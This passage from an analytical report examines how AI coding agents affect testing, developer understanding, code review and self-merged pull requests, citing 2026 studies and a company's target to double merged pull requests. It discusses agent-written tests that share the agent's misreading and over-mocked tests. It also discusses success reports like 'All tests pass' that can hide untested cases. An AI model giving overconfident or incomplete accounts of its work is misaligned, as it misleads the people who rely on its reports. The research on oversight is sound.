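The benchmark's tests came from people who had worked on the projects. In everyday use, the agent often writes both the code and the tests, so a single misunderstanding can make both wrong, as it did with the shop's discount.

Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten and writes tests that match its interpretation exactly. Out of 100 changes, all pass, including the ten that are wrong, so passing the tests leaves the chance of a misreading at 10%. Now suppose someone else writes the tests from the original request. They also misread one in ten, independently of the agent, and make the same mistake as the agent when both misread a request. On average, 81 correct changes and one wrong change pass. The other 18 fail, prompting somebody to reread the request. The chance that a passing change rests on a misreading is now 1 in 82, or about 1.2%.

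Two agents built on the same model would probably fall between these cases, because they may misread a request for the same reasons. An agent's own tests still help catch slips, such as a crash, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended.

Agents can also write faulty tests when they base them on code that already contains a mistake. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite an experiment in which showing a model incorrect code made its tests less accurate and worse at finding bugs. Their own case study follows a woman with no formal software training who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told them. She would recreate a fault and confirm that the test for it failed.

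Her method exposes tests that can never fail, but not tests that check for the wrong behavior. If the shop's developer deliberately removed the discount, `test_discount` would fail as it should, and the developer might conclude that the tests were sound. The healthcare platform also had a report that calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so it left out any check that never ran.

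Another way for tests to miss a fault is to leave out part of the real program. Programmers often replace a slow or inconvenient part, such as a payment service, with a stand-in called a mock. Suppose the shop's totals are in dollars but its payment service expects cents:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def take_payment(total, service):
    service.charge(total)

def test_take_payment():
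    service = Mock()
    take_payment(54, service)
    service.charge.assert_called_with(54)
```

The test passes because the mock accepts any number, but the real service would charge the customer 54 cents for two lamps. The test checks only that the code makes the call the agent expected, and the agent expected the wrong call.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2,168 projects in 2025. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other commits that changed tests. Part of this gap may be because agents work on different projects. In the typical project with many agent commits, the figures were 36% and 28%, and in projects with fewer agent commits the difference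 was negligible.

Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching for words such as "mock" and "fake" in names in the code. They found that agents use more mocks than other contributors in the projects where agents do the most work. A mock is often the right choice, and the study did not measure how many bugs the tests missed, so it does not show that the extra mocks caused tests to miss more bugs.

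### Understanding and skill

If tests can't show whether code is correct, someone has to understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own program without seeing it in full, and extended it with help only from the chatbot.

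In *(Im)Paired Programming*, agent users did the first task faster and more accurately than chatbot users, but understood less of the result. When shown two equivalent pieces of code, agent users picked the one from their own program 59% of the time, against 96% for chatbot users. That gap is unsurprising, since people often don't recognise code they did not type. It is more worrying that agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, with 63% correct against 86%. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what would happen if the code changed, which is probably closer to what a reviewer needs, though the paper suggests those questions may have been too easy.

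On the extension task, the agent users' advantage largely disappeared. The researchers estimate that better starting code raised these users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. Overall, agent users scored 4 points higher, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the study is too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The breakdown is less reliable than the comparison between groups because the researchers could not assign understanding at random.

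Reading the agent's changes may have helped students answer the questions. Those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, against 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next prompt. But the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group already knew more about web programming. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026.

Professional developers may respond differently from students. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared GitHub Copilot's agent with its question-and-answer assistant in an experiment with 24 developers working on existing code. The agent cut the average time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve correctness. With the agent, developers moved from actively collaborating to passively supervising, which could matter more over months than it did in a single experiment.

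Anthropic studied how AI assistance affects learning in a randomised trial with software developers. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, participants completed two tasks with Trio, a lesser-known Python library for programs that do several things at once, and some had access to an AI assistant. All then took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with access to AI scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn least, while those who engaged with it more actively tended to learn as much as people without it. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more active users may have learned more because they were more motivated.

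AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but some benefit remained after the researchers excluded rule-breakers. The study did not involve coding, and its students were trying to learn, while a developer with an agent is usually trying to finish a task, which makes it tempting to ask for the solution instead of an explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which the harm to later unaided work was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

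### How the wording of a report affects checking

None of these studies tested how the wording or confidence of a coding agent's success report affects how much developers check. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty in AI output reduced overreliance. They may have the same effect in reports on finished code, but a developer facing a deadline could also learn to ignore a routine warning. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future work, that showing what an action would change before asking for approval leads to closer review and better decisions.

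The interviews and surveys can't separate the effects of a confident report, a long diff and a short deadline, and a company that wanted more checking would need to know which to change. A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of the report directly. Researchers could give developers the code for the shop's discounts with either the report "All tests pass" or "All tests pass, but I only tried baskets with one item", then count how many opened the diff, tried a basket with two lamps and found the fault.

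## Pull requests merged by their own authors

GitHub records who opened, commented on, approved and merged each pull request. In these records, the developer who set an agent to work usually also merges the result, often without comments from anyone else.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control order forced the company to withdraw it from all customers, and access returned on 1 July. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding problems from real projects. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the 19-day suspension to test whether the stronger model had helped people finish more work.

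Comparing the users of two models is usually misleading, because early adopters may be more skilled or may save their hardest tasks for the newest model. In this case, the government took the model away, so its users did not choose when to switch. Hua identified 297 developers whose pull requests named Fable 5 during its first three days, and 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Claude Code writes the model's name into its commits by default, and some developers copy that line into the pull request description, where Hua could search for it.

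The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the Fable 5 group's merge rate fell from 94% with the model to 91% without it, while the rate of the other group, which hadn't lost a model, fell from 92% to 91% over the same days. The method subtracts the second group's 1-point drop from the first group's 3-point drop and attributes the remaining 2 points to the suspension. This is only right if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

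Hua fitted the real data with the equation

*Y* = *a* + *g* + *b*₀ × *Before* + *b*₁ × *Launch* + *b*₃ × *Restored* + error.

*Y* is 1 if somebody merged the pull request within seven days and 0 otherwise. Each developer has their own *a*, which accounts for lasting differences between people, and each calendar day has its own *g*, for anything that affected everyone that day. *Before*, *Launch* and *Restored* mark pull requests that the Fable 5 group opened before the release, in the first three days of access, and after access returned. The equation compares all three periods with the suspension, so the effect of having access is the average of *b*₁ and *b*₃.

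Hua estimates that access raised the seven-day merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so access may have had no effect. As a check, *b*₀ compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval of −6.2 to +1.1. It is somewhat reassuring that the interval includes zero, but −2.6 is larger in magnitude than Hua's estimate of the effect of access.

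Many developers also used Fable 5 less once it came back. Only 27% of the group's pull requests named it then, compared with 82% at launch. Allowing for this, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for a pull request that actually used Fable 5 (interval −2.6 to +8.0). Data from five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 gave a more precise estimate, but one more open to bias because developers chose when to switch. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the merge rate of the 1,208 developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

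Hua suspects that the older models could already handle most of the work developers give to agents. That is plausible, but the merge rate was also a poor measure of improvement because it was already above 90% before Fable 5 existed.

### What a merge records

Hua looked up which account merged the pull request in 2,019 cases. Authors merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. In every phase of the study, the median time from opening to merging was under half an hour.

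The "author" here is the developer whose account opened the pull request, even if Claude wrote all the code. The same person therefore asked for the work, received the success report and decided to accept the result. Their merge records their belief that the work was done. The developer at the online shop would merge the faulty discount code as readily as a correct version if they took passing tests as proof that it worked. The merge rate would not show whether Fable 5 introduced more or fewer hidden defects than Opus 4.8, because developers would not have noticed those defects when they merged.

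The developer's belief that the agent did the work correctly is still some evidence that it did. Developers closed about 6% of pull requests without merging them, and whoever wrote the request is well placed to notice that the agent has built something else. They may also have read the diff on their own computer before opening the pull request, in which case the half hour on GitHub doesn't measure how long they spent checking. But Hua could not tell whether a person or a script made each merge. Around 16% of the pull requests in the upgrade comparison had at least one automated check that failed or timed out, while only about 6% remained unmerged after a week. So at least one in ten were merged with a failed or timed-out check on their record, though some of those failures were probably harmless.

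### Personal projects and a human baseline

Many of these authors had nobody else to ask for a merge. About two thirds of the pull requests were in the author's own repository, which holds a project's code and history, and owners of hobby projects have always merged their own work. When GitHub listed the author as an outsider to the project, the author still merged 94% of the pull requests that were merged. But merging requires permission, so many of these authors must have been insiders whose membership GitHub keeps private.

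Hua's study was also limited to pull requests whose descriptions named the model. In a check of 1,219 merged pull requests containing Claude's commits, only 1% named it. Pull requests that named a model were merged at about the same rate as those with only Claude Code's standard credit line, but the two groups may still differ in how often their authors asked a colleague for review.

Developers often merge their own pull requests, and self-merging is more common when agents are used. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that submitters had themselves merged 57.6% of the merged human pull requests, compared with 77.5% of the agents'. The data came from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan released in 2025. Most researchers use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100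 stars, which are bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. Five agents opened them, all before August 2025, and OpenAI's Codex accounts for 65%. AIDev also includes a comparison sample of 6,618 pull requests by people.

Both figures are rough. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, inspected the human sample and removed 1,044 pull requests that had come from bots or agents. The agents' figure probably understates how often developers merge the work of agents they launched. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who launches Copilot and merges its pull request therefore counts as someone other than the author.

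The merge rates in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough correction because they cover the same 33,596 pull requests. If the bot accounts never merged their own work, developers merged about 97% of the accepted pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves. This is close to Hua's 95%, even though every project in the subset had at least 100 stars.

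The speed of merging is less distinctive. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, sampled 20,910 human pull requests from mid-2025. The median time to merge was 24 minutes, and 43% took under ten minutes, so merging within half an hour is not unusual on GitHub. Many of these pull requests came from tiny projects, though, and in the most popular third the median was about ten hours. Codex pull requests are the exception, with a median of 30 seconds. That is too short for much review, but Popescu and colleagues suggest that developers may have already looked at the code in Codex's chat window.

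### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, sorted 25,264 pull requests from AIDev by the people involved. A single person handled 88.7% of them, and in 78.9% that person counted as both the reviewer and a contributor of code. Many of these reviewers probably did no more than merge or close the pull request, since Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the full subset. Raida and Hou identified agents' commits by names such as "codex", so a commit that an agent made under the developer's name would count as the developer's own.

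Pull requests had nearly the same merge rate with one person involved (81.2%) as with several (80.3%), Raida told Help Net Security for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). The rates are hard to compare because people working alone mostly handled new features, while groups mostly handled fixes and may gather around changes that look doubtful. The figures also don't show whether groups removed more defects before merging.

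In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found almost equal human involvement, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. They counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they missed approvals given without a comment. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's.

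Review has become more common since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 repositories with pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. This is compatible with Hua's finding that 90% lacked anyone else's approval, because Agarwal and colleagues count a comment by the pull request's own author as human review, and Hua's developers worked mostly in their own repositories.

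In an average project, the developer who launched the agent was the only human taking part in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of pull requests written by people involved only their author. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. But it has declined sharply if the agent is a tool, because the developer is then reviewing their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The person who wrote the request is best placed to catch hidden defects caused by the agent misreading it, but someone else is more likely to notice that the request itself was wrong, or that it conflicts with a part of the code the requester doesn't know.

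Reviewers also appear to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same rise in approval after controlling for the date and size of the change, although only 65% of reviewers showed it. More projects could be reviewing agents' work while each reviewer looks less closely, but the reviewers may equally have learned which tasks suit an agent.

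Some projects let software merge a change automatically once its checks pass. Hua cites Branco and colleagues' study of such merges as evidence that agents' work is often merged without review. An automatic merge may show only that a developer decided earlier to trust the checks, not what they believed about the finished code.

### What reviewers find

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests, or 22%. When reviewers do comment, they often raise documentation, code style, testing and security as well as whether the code works, according to an analysis of 19,450 comments described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The same paper describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human code. Reviewers also pass on knowledge that the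 agent lacks, such as a project's conventions, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) gives the best indication of what review can catch. It examined 475 merged pull requests from Claude Code, of which 214 were revised between submission and merging, and 102 of those revisions fixed bugs. More than a fifth of the merged pull requests therefore arrived with a bug that someone found in time. People's own pull requests needed revision almost as often (41.5%, against 45.1% for Claude Code), so the revisions don't show that the agent was unusually error-prone. They do suggest that merging pull requests as submitted would let in a fair number of bugs, unless developers can tell which changes are safe to merge without review.

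Developers do seem to try to review the riskier changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Faulty tests don't break the product, but later reviewers who treat a passing test as proof will be relying on tests that nobody read.

GitHub warns in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code even though it adds more redundancy. The evidence is thinner than the warning implies, because the research behind it covered a single Python project and measured the emotion in reviewers' comments, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*.

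A correlation between review comments and merging doesn't show that the comments affected the decision. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Discussion may make agents' pull requests less likely to be merged, but reviewers may also comment more on poor work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports a merge rate of 45.2% for pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.4% for those with only human reviewers. This gap could arise because AI reviewers comment on whatever is submitted, while people may skip changes they don't intend to merge.

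### Descriptions and merge rates

Watanabe and colleagues compared pull request descriptions written by five agents and found that only Codex often used headings and lists. Codex also had the highest merge rate and the shortest wait. Well-organised descriptions may help reviewers decide faster, but the agents also differ in other ways that could explain these results.

| Agent | Account that opens the pull request | Merge rate | Median time to merging or closure |
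|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Developer's | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Developer's | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Developer's | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Its own | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| Copilot | Its own | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The three agents that work through the developer's account have the three highest merge rates and the three shortest times. Popescu and colleagues point out that Codex opens a pull request only after a person has agreed to it. Copilot can open a draft unprompted. Much of the filtering therefore happens before a Codex pull request exists, regardless of how its description is formatted. Watanabe and colleagues make no causal claim, and five agents are too few to separate the effect of writing style from that of workflow.

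Differences between projects can reverse a comparison of merge rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Pull requests from agents that did not disclose their involvement had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than people's, but agents had done more of their work in projects that accept nearly everything. Within the same repository, and after allowing for size, tool and month, the agents' rate was 4 points lower.

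*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 18,256 pull requests with descriptions written by Copilot. Projects merged these pull requests more often and reviewed them faster than others, but developers chose when to use the feature and may have used it on simpler changes. Duma and colleagues cite a finding that pull requests whose descriptions did not match the code were merged less often and waited longer. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, or the changes may have been confused to begin with, leading to confused descriptions.

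*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) scored how closely the text of each change's description resembled its diff, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's. But this score is a weak test of whether a description is true. The description "10% off orders over $40" would closely resemble the shop's faulty code, because the comment above the error has almost the same wording.

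## A company that set out to double merged pull requests

Most developers in Hua's study worked alone in their own repositories. In a company, colleagues normally review each other's changes, and managers can set targets for how many changes engineers merge. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

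*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company, which it does not name, from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company was close to an ideal place for AI to succeed because it was young, keen on the technology and willing to pay for as much of it as engineers wanted. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Some employers have pushed AI adoption harder, such as Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

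In April 2026, ten months after the email, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. On the company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, the ratio was 2.31, so the company had met its target two months early.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Output might have risen for other reasons, and the engineers who adopted AI first were already opening more pull requests than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared each developer with their own past, using a staggered difference-in-differences method.

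Suppose Ana starts using AI in July and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while Ben, who never uses it, goes from 20 to 24 over the same period. Ana's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and Ben's by 1.2, so the method estimates the effect of AI as a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. If Carla starts in November and shows a similar jump then, a company-wide change in July can't explain both. The email's effect can't be estimated with this comparison because everyone received it on the same day.

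The equation is

log *Y* = *a* + *g* + *b* × *Adopted* + error.

*Y* is the number of pull requests a developer has in a month, and *Adopted* is 1 once the developer has started using AI. As in Hua's equation, each developer has their own *a* and each period (here a month) has its own *g*. The estimate covers 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did, according to the tools' usage logs. The estimated *b* is 0.201, which means 1.22 times as many pull requests.

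That figure averages light and heavy users. When He and colleagues accounted for each developer's running total of AI-written lines, starting to use AI was associated with about 12% more pull requests, and each doubling of the total with a further 1.7%. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together correspond to 1.46 times as many pull requests. The rest of the doubling happened in months when output was also rising among people with no recorded AI use.

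The email itself seems to have had little direct effect. In a model with a single before-and-after term for the mandate, that term is about 10%, but it falls slightly below zero once the model includes accumulated use. He and colleagues call the mandate a catalyst because it prompted many engineers to start using AI.

The 1.46 figure is probably too high. Someone who ships more code for any reason also accumulates more AI-written lines, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not adopted yet, gave average gains of 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These estimates are imprecise because few such people were left by early 2026. However, 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written, which makes AI look less useful than it was.

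The gain also depended on the age of the code. In an analysis with looser controls, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories dating from 2022 or later and a statistically insignificant 12% more in older ones. This supports the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI helps less on mature projects, and may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on old and complicated code, were slower with AI.

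### Checks for gaming

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This growth in size is hard to reconcile with engineers widely splitting changes into smaller pull requests to meet the target. Larger pull requests do not prove that more work got done, however, since AI tends to write wordier code. Agarwal and colleagues found that studies elsewhere disagree about whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than people's.

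Engineers could also have padded the count with easy jobs. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names and estimated how much each type had grown per developer at April 2026 levels of AI use. New features grew by a factor of 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, while maintenance, such as updating dependencies, grew by 1.9, close to the 1.8 for all pull requests. A third of pull requests fitted none of the categories, and these grew least.

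Longer hours explain only a small part of the increase. Developers were active on about 15 days a month instead of 14, and the share of activity outside their normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. But pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, and the researchers attribute at most a fifth of the total gain to extra days.

The growth in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Engineers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, which is useful, or they may have been fixing new bugs that AI had introduced, and either would raise the merge count.

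### Fewer written comments, more silent approvals

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times between early 2025 and April 2026, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review, in which an AI system comments on the change, rose from about 19% to about 84%. Automated review has spread more slowly elsewhere. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI agents took part in 36% of reviews in projects that adopted them gradually.

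Human review also became thinner. Substantive reviews, which contain at least one written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals stayed near 50%, but 50% of a much larger number is a lot more approvals. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

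| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but this increase made up only 26 of the 210 extra pull requests. Another 96 were approved without comment, and 88 had no human review.

A reviewer who approved without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have had less to add because an automated reviewer had already pointed out the small mistakes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review heavily at a large multinational, reports that AI review cleared away low-level issues but that the extra volume also led to shallow review, which could also explain silent approvals.

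Waiting times suggest that reviewers at the company were short of time. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this threshold fell in 2026. For pull requests with a substantive review, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company sped up merging again by sending fewer changes through written review, and late in the period it began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

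The decline in review affected human-written code too, and reviewers did not treat AI's work more lightly. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labeled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, without going through more rounds of revision.

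### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The merge rate stayed flat and the revert rate, if anything, fell. The revert rate should have risen if reviewers were missing serious faults they used to catch. Reverts per developer grew more slowly than pull requests, and pull requests with the AI label were less likely to be reverted than comparable ones without it. Engineers may have given AI the safer jobs, but the company-wide revert rate did not rise even though AI was by then writing most of the code.

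Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so He and colleagues also looked for follow-up fixes. They checked whether each pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests. But authors also opened new features 4.8 points more often, which defects in the earlier change wouldn't explain, so they were apparently just busier. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant excess of fixes within either one week or two.

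This finding is the best evidence in the study against the worry that less review lets in more bugs. It is consistent with the company's reviewers having spent much of their time on changes that were already sound. It also counts against the theory that the surge in bug fixes was mostly engineers cleaning up after AI.

The test is imprecise, though, because developers opened so many pull requests that 45.5% were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author anyway. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about two percentage points, so AI could have caused one extra fix for every 50 pull requests without the test detecting it. The researchers also could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they did not count fixes by other developers.

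### Defects outside the measurements

A revert records a fault that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, so the shop's discount error would not count. If a colleague corrects the rule three months later, neither the revert rate nor the follow-up test registers the error.

He and colleagues had no data on incidents, such as outages, and no access to the company's issue tracker. They also could not measure maintainability, or how easily engineers can change the code later. A design fault, such as discount code copied into nine places, may do no harm until the company wants to add a second kind of discount. Every merged pull request at this company goes live automatically, so there was no further inspection before release to catch what reviewers missed.

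The data also cover only a short period. The share of AI-labelled pull requests climbed fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the data stop in April 2026. Much of the code that went through the new review process had been running for less than half a year by then, so He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against an acute collapse in quality, but not as proof that quality was unharmed.

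Companies could collect better evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for examining defects after they are found. For each one, a company would record how serious it was, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review the change had received. The study by He and colleagues had the review records but no list of defects to match with them.

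### Does Goodhart's law apply?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before June 2025, a rise in merged pull requests at this company was reasonable evidence that engineers were getting more done. Goodhart's law predicts that this evidence would become weaker once engineers knew management wanted the number to double.

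David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can become misleading when it is used as a target. The best known is adversarial, where people game the measure. Researchers who studied the company found little sign of gaming, although they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate real acceleration from inflated pull request counts. Comparing the company with similar ones that adopted AI without announcing a target would help separate the two.

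The other three can occur without bad faith. In the regressional form, the measure is only loosely related to the goal, so part of any increase is worth little. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. METR's "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, would have this effect on a count of pull requests. In the causal form, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure may leave the goal unchanged, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes. For instance, good teams might merge a lot because they understand their product, and merging more would not give another team that understanding.

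The extremal form, in which a measure works within its usual range and fails outside it, fits this company best. At 21 pull requests per developer, colleagues could look at nearly everything, so the number of merges was also roughly the number of changes that a second person had seen. At 44 they could not keep up, and almost a third of the merged pull requests had no human review. Engineers were doing real work, but a merge no longer implied the same scrutiny, and management could not have seen the difference from the target alone.

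The target is less clearly to blame. The gain followed engineers' use of AI more closely than the date of the email, and review has also thinned in places without such a target. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code declined in leading open-source AI projects as output grew, though wordier AI code could account for some of that decline. Reviewers at this company might still have fallen behind if nobody had counted merges. The target may have mattered mainly because it gave managers a reason to see the result as a success.

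None of this shows whether the company was harmed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that the strong form is more likely when extreme gaps are not too rare. The harm from software defects may well be distributed like that. Most defects are minor, like the shop's $6 overcharge, but a few are as serious as the loss of Lemkin's database. A steady revert rate is some evidence about common faults but very little about rare disasters, so the company could look healthy on this measure until it had an expensive failure.

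### Code written and software released

Merging a pull request is only one step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's effect remains at each later step. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They then paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that work alongside the developer.

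| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines of code but published only a fifth more releases. Some of the extra lines are surely padding, but that can't explain why pull requests rose three times as much as releases. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool with no AI, and found a 23% increase in commits. That is too small to explain the 109% increase for agents.

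Their explanation is that each step combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing or testing, and neither can easily replace the other. If the previous step produces *A* times as much while people put in the same effort, the next step produces

*G* = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The constants come from fitting a simple model to the autocomplete results. With autocomplete, lines of code grow 3.28 times, so *G* is 1.54, which predicts 54% more files. The measured increase was 51%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, *A*⁻³ would shrink to zero and *G* would stop at 1.59. Agents do better than this formula predicts at the middle steps, presumably because they also help with commits and pull requests.

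Releases are an imperfect measure of output. One release may contain more changes than it used to, and the sample covers only public repositories and developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. But app stores show a similar pattern. The monthly number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

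Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that the remaining bottlenecks include technical tasks that AI does not do well. Companies can respond by moving people to later stages, such as merging and maintenance. The company with the doubling target mostly turned to automated review instead, and the model helps explain why its merges grew so much. In the model, AI output that needs human review is worth nothing until someone reviews it. At the company, pull requests that no person had looked at went live and counted in full. Its merge count would have doubled whether or not automated reviewers catch what colleagues used to catch. If they do, the company has removed a real bottleneck, but if they don't, it has postponed part of the work until customers or engineers run into the defects.

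## Amazon's usage targets, outages and sign-off rule

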